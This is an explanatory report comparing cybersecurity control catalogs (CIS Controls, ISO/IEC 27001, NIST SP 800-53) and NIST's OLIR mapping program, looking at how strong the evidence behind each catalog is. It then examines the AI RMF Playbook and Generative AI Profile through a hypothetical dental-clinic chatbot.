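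The list began with experts who, in CIS's words, "shared and argued until we reached an agreement". They informally checked whether each recommendation was useful against a list of publicly known attacks. Since 2013 CIS has also worked with the team behind Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly analysis of thousands of incidents, to match the attacks in it to defences. CIS's *Turning Threat Intelligence Into Action* does the same for the 2026 edition. The incident data can show that intruders often log in with stolen passwords, but people still have to judge which safeguard would have stopped them.

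CIS released version 8.1 of its Controls in June 2024 and is collecting ideas for version 9. It offers the Controls for free and does not certify organisations that adopt them, according to SaltyCloud's *CIS Controls*.

### Three meanings of "mature"

People who contrast cybersecurity with AI usually assume that cyber controls are mature. This could mean that practitioners widely agree on them, that an assessor can test whether they are in place, or that evidence shows they reduce harm. These qualities don't always go together. For example, dentists might all agree that the office computer belongs in a locked cupboard, and an assessor could check the lock, even if nobody had measured whether it reduces theft.

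The catalogs largely agree on what to include. NIST, the international committees behind ISO/IEC 27001 and CIS's volunteers all list backups, software updates, logs and limits on administrators' access. They didn't reach these conclusions independently, since each group knows the others' catalogs and CIS keeps its list aligned with NIST's framework.

There is less agreement on how much of each control is enough and which controls should come first. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) faced this problem when it built Cybertrack, the state's programme for assessing local governments' security. According to CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, the centre could not reasonably apply any existing control standard in full, including the CIS Controls, which it considers well prioritized.

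Whether an assessor can test for a control depends on how it is worded. Safeguard 5.3 takes a few minutes to check. The assessor exports the list of accounts with their last login dates and looks for any that are still enabled after more than 45 days without a login. For A.5.3, someone who understands the business first has to decide which duties conflict, and two competent auditors may disagree. Most cyber controls fall somewhere between these two, and NIST's written procedures reduce the room for disagreement but don't eliminate it.

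Evidence of reduced harm is the hardest of the three to find. Researchers have looked for it in two main ways, by comparing safeguards with attackers' known methods and by comparing organisations that have a control with those that don't.

### The Community Defense Model

CIS took the first approach in its Community Defense Model, which it introduced in July 2020 (CIS, 2020) and updated to version 2.0 in September 2021 (CIS, 2021). The analysts first identified the five most important types of attack: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders, and targeted intrusions. For each type, they listed the techniques that attackers use, taken from ATT&CK, and called the list an attack pattern. They then recorded which safeguards defend against each technique, by either preventing or detecting it. Curtis Dukes of CIS told Tripwire, a security company, that the analysis drew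 on 35 sources of threat data.

The headline figure is a simple proportion:

coverage = techniques in the pattern that at least one safeguard prevents or detects ÷ all techniques in the pattern

The 56 safeguards in IG1 cover 77% of the techniques in malware attacks, 78% in ransomware, 83% in targeted intrusions, and 86% in both web application hacking and insider misuse. For all five types combined, CIS reports 77% coverage for IG1 and 91% for the full list. The other 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points, which supports CIS's advice to start with IG1. Safeguard 4.1, a process for setting up computers and software securely, contributes the most.

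CIS's 77% is the share of attack techniques that IG1 defends against, not the share of attacks it stops. Suppose a ransomware gang needs ten techniques to get from a fake email to an encrypted disk, and a clinic's safeguards cover eight. The attack fails if any of those eight is essential, but succeeds if the gang can replace them all with techniques the clinic hasn't prepared for. The clinic's actual protection could therefore be much better or much worse than 80%.

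The model also doesn't account well for safeguards that work indirectly. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, an article promoting the model, concedes that ATT&CK may not list basic steps such as an equipment inventory as defences, although other safeguards depend on them. For example, a clinic may fail to update a computer that is missing from its inventory.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes a British test of Cyber Essentials, a short list of controls that the UK government requires of some contractors. The researchers invented four companies and drew 200 real software vulnerabilities at random. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that could affect at least one company. But the study assumed that every company installs updates promptly and that attackers pick vulnerabilities at random. Real attackers pick the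 ones worth the effort, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

CIS avoids the second assumption because it starts from methods that attackers have used, but it still makes the first, since its percentages apply to safeguards that work as intended. In *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), a June webinar, CIS promised to release version 3.0 of the model this year, with an analysis of the stage at which each safeguard stops an attack. That should help a clinic spot gaps in its defences, but researchers have to study clinics to learn how often those with such defences suffer break-ins.

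### What insurance claims add

Woods and Seymour collected studies that compare real organisations, and included only those of real systems exposed to real attackers. They found 18, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, and extracted 128 measured links between security practices and results such as infections or insurance claims. Both have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data are among those they review.

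Insurers are a useful source because a claim usually means that somebody lost money, whereas an infected laptop may do no damage. The insurance broker Marsh compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. For each control it calculated a ratio:

ratio = probability of a claim without the control ÷ probability of a claim with it

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

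| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing unneeded software and closing unneeded connections) | 5.58 |
| Management of administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Organisations that did not harden their systems were between five and six times as likely to make a claim as those that did. In another study, Fortune 500 companies with more open connections to the internet had more signs of intrusion. CIS, using a quite different method, also ranked secure configuration first. Fast updating is the other practice that does well in almost every study. Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely.

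None of these studies was a randomized trial, so the ratios may partly reflect other differences between organisations. In one study of ransomware, 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without. MFA can't restore an encrypted file, so Woods and Seymour suspect that organisations with MFA are better run and recover more easily for that reason. The bias can also go the other way, because banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks. *SoK*, an earlier review by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple comparisons can even make security spending appear to increase risk.

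An organisation's size can obscure the effect of its controls. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network, and dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

The evidence on MFA is the most puzzling. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%, and Google found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks. Yet in Marsh's study of whole organisations, MFA had the smallest effect of all 11 controls. Companies may have left a few accounts unprotected, and an intruder needs only one. Marsh's clients may also be large enough to attract attackers who can get around MFA. Microsoft and Google were also assessing their own products. *Blueprint Basics* (Klein, 2026), a November guide for small businesses, still makes MFA the first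 step. That seems reasonable for a flower shop, which has few accounts to overlook and probably attracts few attackers who can get around MFA.

Backups are a similar case. The ransomware study found no statistical difference in how often victims with and without backups paid. But victims with the "ability to recover" paid in 65% of cases, against 84% for the rest, and they paid a smaller share of the original demand. Woods and Seymour call this result somewhat tautological, since anyone who can restore the files has less need to pay. It still matters to anyone writing or using a catalog, because a practice that has never tried to restore a file can truthfully report that it has backups but would not meet the CSF's outcome.

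Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They therefore doubt that governments reduce risk by mandating specific controls, and prefer public services that make good practice easier, such as the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. This calls into question the requirement that federal systems follow SP 800-53, though their own evidence doesn't entirely support them. In an Israeli survey, 80% of organisations reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those that had six easy measures in place, including MFA, strong passwords and prompt updates. The answers are self-reported, and the organisations that took those measures may have been more careful in other ways too. Still, a required minimum could plausibly help organisations that have almost no controls.

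The review also has gaps that affect some catalogs more than others. Researchers can scan a company's web and mail servers from outside, so they have studied those most. They know much less about internal controls such as separation of duties, and most of SP 800-53's thousand or so items don't appear in the review at all. Those controls can still be useful, and many rest on sound technical reasoning. For example, a clinic can know without a trial that a receptionist who has no access to the backups can't delete them.

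Cyber controls are therefore mature in that they are widely agreed on and assessors can test for most of them. Only a few, chiefly hardening systems and updating software promptly, have consistent evidence that they reduce harm, and that evidence is correlational. Regulators who required proof of reduced harm before adding an AI safeguard to a catalog would be asking for more than NIST, ISO or CIS asked of most of their own controls. It would be fairer to ask whether AI developers agree on the safeguard and whether an outsider can check that it works as described.

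## The OLIR program: how mappings are made and how far they can be trusted

The chain of forty clinics that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may already follow the CIS Controls, report to its board in the CSF's terms, and hold a government contract that requires controls from SP 800-53. All four documents cover backups and administrators' access, so the chain needs to know where they overlap, or it will waste a lot of work by handling each one separately. NIST collects tables of such overlaps in its National Online Informative References (OLIR) program, which anyone can search and download.

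### From a printed column to an online catalog

In the first editions of the CSF, NIST printed the references in a column beside the outcomes. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024), the program's guidance for people who submit mappings, explains that NIST printed only a small subset of the possible references to keep its frameworks readable. The column also went out of date. CSF 1.1, from 2018, still pointed to Revision 4 of SP 800-53 after NIST published Revision 5 in September 2020.

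The program's web page, *National Online Informative References Program* (2020), dates from that same month, and NIST published the first edition of an overview in November. CSF 2.0 has no printed column. NIST released the framework's crosswalk to SP 800-53 for public comment in May 2024 (Inside Cybersecurity, *NIST asks for feedback on online mapping of CSF 2.0*, 2024), nearly three months after it published the framework. NIST can now correct or extend the links without reissuing the framework.

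*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of the overview, gives another reason for a shared catalog. Analysts used to copy two documents into a spreadsheet and look for matching passages, often starting from the section headings. Many people did this for the same pair of documents, duplicating an enormous amount of work, and their differing opinions produced inconsistent links. A published mapping saves most of that work, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a user who downloads one expert's links doesn't see the ones another expert would have made.

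### How a mapping enters the catalog

Every mapping in the program compares two documents. The *focal document* is always a NIST publication, such as the CSF or SP 800-53. The *reference document* can be another standard, a regulation, or even a product or a training course. Suppose a dental association has written a security guide for its members and wants to link it to the CSF. Barrett and colleagues set out eight steps:

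1. The association signs a participation agreement and asks NIST for an account.
2. It downloads a template, a spreadsheet with an entry for every element of the CSF, and fills in the matching parts of its guide. It leaves an entry blank if the guide has nothing on the subject.
3. It enters the mapping in NIST's submission tool with a contact address, version numbers, and a yes or no for whether every part of the guide has a link.
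4. It posts the mapping on a public website.
5. NIST screens the submission and raises any problems with the association.
6. NIST lists the mapping as a draft and invites public comments for 30 days. The association then has 30 days to respond. NIST can consult outside experts if it lacks the knowledge to judge a response.
7. NIST changes the status to "final" and announces the mapping.
8. The association keeps the mapping up to date, and NIST archives or removes it when nobody maintains it or the guide becomes obsolete.

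How much review an update gets depends on what it changes. If the association changes or removes existing links in a way that affects users, the mapping goes through the full review again. An update that only adds links gets another 30-day comment period, and one that corrects a typing error gets none. Because the association hosts the file, NIST also publishes a checksum, a code computed from the file's contents that would no longer match if someone altered the file. A clinic can use it to confirm that it has downloaded the file NIST screened, but not to judge the quality of the links.

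### Types of relationship

The program accepts three styles of mapping. A *concept crosswalk* records only that two elements are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives the example of a standard whose control on identity governance links to AC-2, SP 800-53's control on managing accounts. The link does not specify whether the two controls are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other.

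The CSF's own references are crosswalks. An engineer can therefore use the link from PR.AA-05 (the outcome on access permissions) to AC-6 to see where to look next, but not to judge how much of the outcome AC-6 would achieve.

A *supportive relationship mapping* records how one element helps to achieve another. The basic types are "supports" and "is supported by", and the help can be partial. The mapper can add one of three properties:

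- *Example of*: the supporting element is one way among several. An encrypted drive in another building is an example of a way to protect backups, and a cloud service might do as well.
- *Integral to*: the result is impossible without it. Restoring some files is integral to testing a backup.
- *Precedes*: it has to come first but isn't part of the result. A practice needs a list of its computers before it can be sure of backing them all up.

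The same style has types for elements with identical wording, elements with equivalent meaning, and pairs with no relationship. Another type, "contrary", marks elements that contradict each other. For example, one rule might require the practice to keep old backups for seven years while another requires it to delete patient data after five. A bare crosswalk would link the two rules without showing that they conflict.

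A *set theory relationship mapping* compares what two elements contain. There are five possible results:

| Relationship of the first to the second | First element | Second element |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | Copy the records nightly | Copy the records nightly and encrypt the copies |
| Superset of | Copy the records nightly and encrypt the copies | Copy the records nightly |
| Equal | Restore sample files every month | Once a month, check that a few files can be restored |
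| Intersects with | Copy the records nightly and encrypt the copies | Copy the records nightly and restore sample files monthly |
| No relationship | Copy the records nightly | Lock the server cupboard |

The mapper must also give a *rationale*, the basis for comparing the two elements. A syntactic rationale compares their wording, a semantic one compares their meanings, and a functional one compares what happens when an organisation carries them out. The choice can change the result. CSF 1.1 has an outcome on credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes", and NIST's Privacy Framework has nearly the same sentence with "individuals" in place of "users". The two outcomes intersect if the mapper compares their wording. If the mapper compares their meanings, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing, but the CSF outcome is a subset if users are only some of the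 individuals. NIST's own mapping gives the rationale as "semantic" and the relationship as "equal".

Mappers can add a strength score from 0 to 10. Equal elements get 10 and unrelated ones get 0. Other pairs get 7 to 9 if they are much more similar than dissimilar, 4 to 6 if the two are roughly in balance, and 1 to 3 if they are much more dissimilar. Barrett and colleagues prescribe no method for choosing the score, so one expert may give a 7 where another gives a 5. They also tell mappers to choose the rationale and relationship that maximize the score, which probably encourages mappers to look for the closest defensible match but also pushes scores up. A clinic comparing two mappings should therefore give little weight to a difference of a point or two.

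### Chains of mappings

The clinics might find a mapping from the CIS Controls to the CSF and another from ISO/IEC 27001 to the CSF, but none between the two catalogs. For this situation, OLIR has a tool that puts elements of two reference documents side by side if both link to the same element of a focal document. NIST calls the result a *derived relationship mapping*. How much the clinics can conclude from it depends on the types of the original links.

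Some chains are sound. Number five backup tasks as follows: (1) copy the records nightly, (2) encrypt the copies, (3) log who handles the drive, (4) restore sample files monthly, and (5) write a plan for working without the computers. Now take three controls that consist of these tasks:

A = {1}, B = {1, 2}, C = {1, 2, 4}

A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, so A is a subset of C. A clinic that has put C in place has done everything in A, but a clinic with only A in place has done just one of C's three tasks.

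Overlaps don't carry along a chain in this way. Let A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {1, 4}, which intersect because they share task 1. Each version of C below also intersects B, yet A and C can have any of the five relationships:

| C | What B and C share | Relationship of A to C |
|---|---|---|
| {4, 5} | 4 | No relationship |
| {1, 5} | 1 | Intersects with |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 1 | Subset of |
| {1, 2} | 1 | Superset of |
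| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | Equal |

Someone who knows only that A intersects B and B intersects C therefore knows nothing about A and C.

Subset links can also fail when they connect two controls through the same CSF outcome. The CSF's backup outcome covers both protecting backups and testing them. One catalog might have a control that requires only encryption, {2}, and another a control that requires only test restores, {4}. Both are subsets of the outcome, so the tool would put them side by side, although they have no task in common. This can easily happen because outcomes are broad and controls are narrow. Linking controls through something narrower, such as a single task, is safer because two controls that both contain that task share at least that much.

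A and C must also overlap if each includes enough of B. If B has ten tasks, and A includes seven of them and C includes six, then A and C share at least three, since 7 + 6 − 10 = 3. The strength scores can't be used for this calculation, because a score of 7 is an expert's impression of similarity, not a count of seven tasks in ten.

Keller and colleagues trace an actual chain of mappings through SP 800-53, starting from SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Requirement 3.4.1, which covers standard configurations and inventories of systems, links to SP 800-53's control CM-8 on inventories. CM-8 links to four CSF outcomes: ID.AM-01 and ID.AM-02, on inventories of hardware and software; PR.PS-03, on maintaining and replacing hardware; and DE.CM-09, on monitoring computers for signs of attack. A contractor that keeps a complete inventory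 has clearly made progress on the first two outcomes. The inventory will also help it decide which machines to replace or monitor, but won't by itself detect an intruder.

The overview presents these four outcomes as places for an analyst to focus, and describes inferences from derived mappings as neither verified nor authoritative. Even when a derived link is marked "equal", an organisation with one element in place may not comply with the other, partly because two organisations can fill in the same control's blanks differently. For example, they can set different review frequencies under AC-6(7).

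Supportive links need the same caution. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. An encrypted drive supports nightly backups, and nightly backups support keeping a clinic open in an emergency, but the drive doesn't help in a power cut. Readers can infer even less from crosswalks, which have no relationship type.

Missing links can mislead as well. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and leave out tenuous ones, since a table that links everything to everything is useless. A clinic therefore can't conclude that two controls are unrelated because a crosswalk doesn't link them. Two controls that have no counterpart in the CSF may also be related, since both may deal with a subject that the CSF leaves out.

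### What NIST checks

According to the March 2026 draft of NIST's guide to informative references, NIST tests to a limited extent whether a submission conforms to the program's specification, but does not test whether mappings from outside NIST are correct. This is narrower than the screening for "completeness and accuracy" that Barrett and colleagues describe. The FAQ on the program's site says that listed references come with "no guarantees or endorsements", and NIST leaves it to users to do their own due diligence before they make security decisions.

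The catalog does help users judge where a mapping came from by naming its developer and labelling it *bilateral* or *unilateral*. In a bilateral mapping, NIST owns both the reference and focal documents, and it either made the links itself or validated someone else's. A unilateral mapping involves another organisation's document, and NIST has not validated the links. The dental association's mapping would be unilateral, as would any mapping from the CIS Controls or ISO/IEC 27001.

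Keller and colleagues recommend bilateral mappings over unilateral ones, mappings by a document's owner over those by outsiders, and mappings with relationship types over crosswalks. Preferring owners makes sense because they know what their text means, but they may also want their documents to look useful. For example, a company that sells backup software can map its own product to the CSF and has a commercial reason to find as many links as possible. The participation agreement forbids the company to use NIST's name or logo in related advertising or to imply that NIST endorses the product, but it doesn't make the links more accurate.

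That leaves public comment as the main check on whether a unilateral mapping is right. It works only if someone who knows both documents compares them during the 30-day comment period, which is more likely for a widely used standard than for a guide for dentists. Readers can also send corrections at any time after the mapping is listed.

Scarfone and colleagues suggest that, before mapping a whole document, an expert map a representative sample and ask other experts to review it, which reduces individual bias and inconsistency. They also recommend writing down who the mapping is for, what it is meant to help them do, and the reason for each link. These precautions are sensible, but the program doesn't require two experts to map the same documents independently and compare their answers. A listing therefore gives no figure for how often a second expert would agree with the first.

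People who know these documents well still make small mistakes. The 2024 overview quotes a CSF 2.0 outcome under the number PR.AC-01 instead of PR.AA-01. The submission guidance uses AC-13 to show how to enter an SP 800-53 control, although NIST had already withdrawn AC-13. These mistakes do no harm in explanatory examples, but in a published mapping, a wrong number would send a clinic to an item that has moved or doesn't exist. Readers can catch a wrong number by looking it up, but to catch a poor match between two real controls, they have to read and understand both.

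### The 2026 guide

NIST published the final version of SP 1347 on 25 August 2026. *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Informative References Quick-Start Guide* (Quinn, Eliot and colleagues, 2026) introduces three ways to access the references. The simplest is a spreadsheet of all those published so far for CSF 2.0. The second, the CSF 2.0 Reference Tool, lets a user choose particular references in a web browser and export them. The third, the OLIR catalog, also covers other NIST publications and produces the derived mappings.

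The guide has two sample uses, which the March draft sets out in detail. In the first, an organisation starts with SP 800-221A, a set of outcomes for including technology risks in its overall risk management. It follows a crosswalk to the CSF's cybersecurity outcomes, and then another to SP 800-53's controls and their assessment procedures. This is a reasonable way to find controls. An executive who works backwards from test results to the outcomes in SP 800-221A has much weaker grounds for a conclusion, because a satisfactory test of AC-6 is little evidence that the organisation manages its technology risks well.

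In the second sample use, an organisation that already follows the CSF wants to adopt ISO/IEC 27001 as well. It exports the crosswalk between the two and works out which requirements it already meets, which it doesn't, which conflict, and what the gaps will cost to close. For the forty clinics, this could replace several weeks of reading with a few days of checking. They would still have to assess their own risks and write a Statement of Applicability, and the certification auditor would want to see the safeguards themselves. Keller and colleagues say that the references can help an organisation comply but don't demonstrate or certify compliance.

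### Mapping with AI

The March draft also recommends exporting the reference data and giving it to AI tools to analyse, compare or map. It argues that official identifiers and human-made links anchor an AI tool's reasoning and help it avoid *hallucinated* mappings, which are plausible links the tool has made up. This should work well against invented control numbers, which software can check against NIST's list, but less well when the tool links two real controls that have little to do with each other.

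The draft gives a more optimistic account of derived mappings than the program's own overview does. It says that they "connect transitive logic relationships across documents", and suggests that AI tools can find overlaps and gaps that nobody has mapped. A relationship is *transitive* if it carries along a chain, as "subset of" does and "intersects with" doesn't. An AI tool that treated every link as transitive would produce false matches much faster than a person could. The abstract of the final guide makes the use of AI conditional on organisations continuously evaluating and improving it.

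NIST is more careful in a separate draft guide from August 2026, on using AI to analyse an organisation's cybersecurity against the CSF. It expects AI to cut the time needed for the first draft of a CSF profile from weeks to hours, but wants qualified people to review AI-assisted mappings, especially where there is little published reference data to check them against. Each mapping should keep its identifiers, its sources and a status label. In the draft's glossary, the label for links that an expert has not yet validated is "Proposed / Derived". Without such a label, a clinic that receives the table third-hand could easily assume that an expert had validated an AI-generated mapping.

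The draft also suggests running several AI tools and comparing their results. Reviewers can then start with the links on which the tools disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because tools trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

Anyone can use NIST's methods, including to map AI documents. In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework, a private body, published *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1*, which uses the set-theory style to link NIST's generative AI profile to the body's own list of controls. A reader can look up what "subset of" means in such a table, but has to read both documents to check whether the relationship holds.

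## The AI RMF Playbook and Generative AI Profile: what lies beneath the AI outcomes

An engineer who starts from the CSF's outcome on access permissions can follow NIST's links down to AC-6 and the steps for testing it. Beneath the AI RMF, NIST has put an online Playbook and a profile for generative AI. The Playbook covers every outcome, while the profile deals with AI that produces text, images and other content. MEASURE 2.6, the outcome on safety, is a good test of both documents because it concerns what an AI system does as well as how its owner is organised.

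Suppose the chain of forty clinics wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions at night. It would rent a large language model, a system trained on text to write replies, and add its own instructions. Most questions would be harmless, such as when to start brushing again after an extraction. But one patient might ask how many painkillers to take, and another might mention a swelling that makes it hard to swallow, which can be a sign of a life-threatening infection.

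### What MEASURE 2.6 asks for

Under MEASURE 2.6, the chain regularly evaluates the chatbot for the safety risks it has already identified. Before launch, it shows that the chatbot is safe, that the remaining risk is within the chain's *risk tolerance*, and that the chatbot can fail safely, particularly when a question goes beyond what the chatbot knows. The chain's measurements cover reliability, live monitoring and how quickly staff respond to failures.

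This is a sensible agenda. Failing safely, for example, could mean passing the patient to an on-call dentist instead of guessing at a dose. But whether the chatbot meets the outcome depends on the risk tolerance, which the chain sets itself. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, but does not prescribe a level. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST asks the organisation to define a reasonable one. The chain could accept a dangerous answer in one emergency out of 1,000, or in one out of 20, and the second choice would make the outcome much easier to meet.

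So far the chain has an identifier it can cite, but no specific action, no rule for selecting one and no test.

### The Playbook

The Playbook suggests actions for every subcategory of the AI RMF. For MEASURE 2.6, NIST's *Measure* lists seven, the first of which has five parts. The seven include testing the system under stress, recreating the conditions of past incidents, monitoring the system live, rehearsing the response to a failure, and comparing the results with the organisation's risk tolerance.

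Some of these would help the clinics. Staff could look up published cases of chatbots giving bad medical advice and put similar questions to their own. NIST also suggests *chaos engineering*, which means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. NIST's reading list includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that does this. The clinics could disconnect the on-call dentist's phone during a trial and see what the chatbot tells a patient who needs urgent help.

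The Playbook therefore supplies actions, but they are loosely worded. It doesn't specify how many questions to ask, who should write them, or how many dangerous answers are acceptable. It also has no rule for choosing among its suggestions. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like.

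The Playbook has questions for the organisation to answer in its records, but no assessment procedure. One question is whether the organisation ensured that independent third parties can audit the system. The chain can write "yes", but an auditor who wants to check this has to devise the method. The suggestions are also unnumbered, so a contract between the chain and its software supplier can cite MEASURE 2.6 but has to quote any particular suggestion in full.

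NIST planned to update the Playbook about twice a year. It now intends to do so after it has revised the AI RMF.

### The Generative AI Profile

In the CSF, a profile records one organisation's current or desired outcomes. In the AI RMF, the word can also mean a version of the framework adapted to a particular technology or setting. In July 2024, NIST published its profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which describes 12 risks and more than 200 actions for managing them.

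Four of the risks are that generative AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computers, spread falsehoods, or produce obscene and abusive images. Another three are that it could give users false, dangerous or biased content. The other five are privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, environmental damage, unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems (including excessive trust), and untraceable components from suppliers.

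The most obvious risk for the clinics is false content, which NIST calls *confabulation* and most people call hallucination. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

The profile has seven actions under MEASURE 2.6:

| Action | What NIST suggests | What it leaves open for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-001 | Assess harm to people exposed to sexual, offensive or violent material while training or maintaining the system | How to assess the developer's workers |
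| MS-2.6-002 | Assess bias, privacy violations, violence and other problems in the training data | How to inspect data that the developer may not share |
| MS-2.6-003 | Re-evaluate the safety features of *fine-tuned* models (those given further training) when the risk exceeds the tolerance | What the tolerance is |
| MS-2.6-004 | Review outputs for validity and safety, including computer code | How many outputs, and who judges them |
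| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors when it detects threats and anomalies | Which errors, and how fast |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal use | What "properly" means |
| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate whether people can get around the safety measures | How often, and by what methods |

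The identifiers improve on the Playbook because a supplier's contract can cite MS-2.6-007 and both sides can find the same sentence. The actions are also somewhat more specific, although none is as definite as the CIS rule to disable accounts after 45 days without use.

The profile is weaker at helping organisations choose actions. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, so the chain could filter for confabulation, but under MEASURE 2.6 it would find only MS-2.6-005, on detecting errors and recovering from them. It would miss MS-2.6-004, on reviewing outputs for validity, which NIST tags with dangerous content and supplier components. NIST also warns that an action for developers may not be relevant to *deployers*, organisations that use someone else's AI. But it lists the relevant roles by subcategory, not by action, so the chain has to work out which of the seven actions under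 MEASURE 2.6 apply to it. There is also no baseline set of actions for a small deployer to start with.

The coverage is uneven too. The working group that informed the profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and *content provenance*, meaning where content came from and whether AI made it. The profile has no actions for some subcategories, yet four of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7, the outcome on security, deal at least partly with provenance. Provenance is of little use for a chatbot when every patient already knows it is one.

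NIST may fill some of the gaps with further profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices.

### The missing step

The profile doesn't have assessment procedures like those in SP 800-53A. The chain could write its own control, with a test built in:

*Before launch, and after every change of model, two dentists give the chatbot 50 written descriptions of dental emergencies. The chatbot passes only if it sends all 50 patients to urgent care.*

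An assessor could read the descriptions, run them again and compare the answers. This is about as checkable as a quarterly review of administrators' privileges. But a pass establishes less than it appears to. If the chatbot mishandles a proportion *p* of emergencies, and each answer is independent of the others, then

probability of passing = (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A chatbot that mishandles one emergency in 50 (*p* = 0.02) would still pass 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, the dentists would need about 3,000 descriptions with no failures. Even then, the result would hold only if the descriptions resembled what patients type, with misspellings, missing details and the worst symptom not mentioned until the fourth message.

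Cyber controls have a similar problem when an assessor samples a few accounts from thousands. But the list of accounts is finite, so an assessor can often check them all, whereas nobody can list everything a patient might ask. In action MS-2.5-001, NIST tells organisations not to extrapolate a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments, but the action doesn't specify how broad an assessment has to be.

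### NIST on the limits of measurement

NIST explains why it hasn't filled in such numbers. In the AI RMF, it lists the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of managing AI risk. It warns that people can oversimplify or game a measurement, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. The organisation that deploys a system may also measure risk differently from the one that developed it. For example, the developer of the clinics' model might test whether it helps people make weapons, but not how it answers questions about a swollen jaw.

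The chain also has to decide what to compare the chatbot with before it can call the remaining risk acceptable. NIST notes that an AI system that supports or replaces human work needs some human baseline, which is hard to standardise because people and AI systems do tasks differently. A chatbot that mishandles one emergency in 200 compares poorly with a good dentist but might still be better than an answering machine.

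The position had not changed much by July 2024, when NIST's Generative AI Profile described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature.

NIST's response, in MEASURE 1.1, is to have organisations properly document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The Playbook adds that they should justify leaving a risk unmeasured, and action MS-1.1-009 in the profile gives possible reasons, including technological limits and a shortage of resources. The clinics might record that they can't tell how often a reassuring answer leads a patient to delay treatment, because they never hear from most of those patients.

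Such a record is useful because it stops managers from treating an unmeasured risk as a small one, a mistake NIST explicitly warns against, and gives an insurer something to ask about. But it doesn't settle whether the chain should launch the chatbot. MEASURE 2.6 still requires the chain to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, which it can't do for a risk it has just described as unmeasurable. Managers can also easily cite a shortage of resources to justify skipping any test that looks expensive. NIST concedes that, where organisations can't yet specify a risk tolerance, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable".

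NIST has since released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation puts its system through a set of "events", which produce data on the qualities it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this tailored approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

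The method could help the clinics decide what to ask the chatbot and how to interpret its answers. It is less useful to an insurer comparing two chains, because each chain would produce a different assessment. SP 800-53A also lets assessors adapt its procedures, but all assessors start from the same determination statements.

### Where the crosswalks lead

An engineer can follow links from the CSF to a control catalog, but none of the 12 entries in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* for the AI RMF leads to SP 800-53. NIST made three of the entries, including one that a newer version has replaced. The rest came from standards committees, companies, a university centre and bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

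Most of the crosswalks link the AI RMF to principles, guidance or management requirements. One of NIST's own crosswalks compares the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI with principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and with US and European government texts. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the framework's concepts with those in Japan's guidelines for businesses.

The crosswalks to international standards give clause numbers, but at varying levels of detail. The revised table for ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on managing AI risk, links whole functions of the AI RMF to groups of clauses. For example, it links Govern to clauses on topics including leadership, resources and evaluation. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* goes one level deeper, to categories. It links GOVERN 2, on accountability, to clauses about allocating responsibilities and approving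 an impact assessment.

Microsoft's crosswalk maps individual subcategories of the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The copy that NIST hosts maps GOVERN 1.3, on deciding how much risk management is necessary, to clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. A chain that follows the link learns that it needs a process for assessing risk, which it already knew from the AI RMF.

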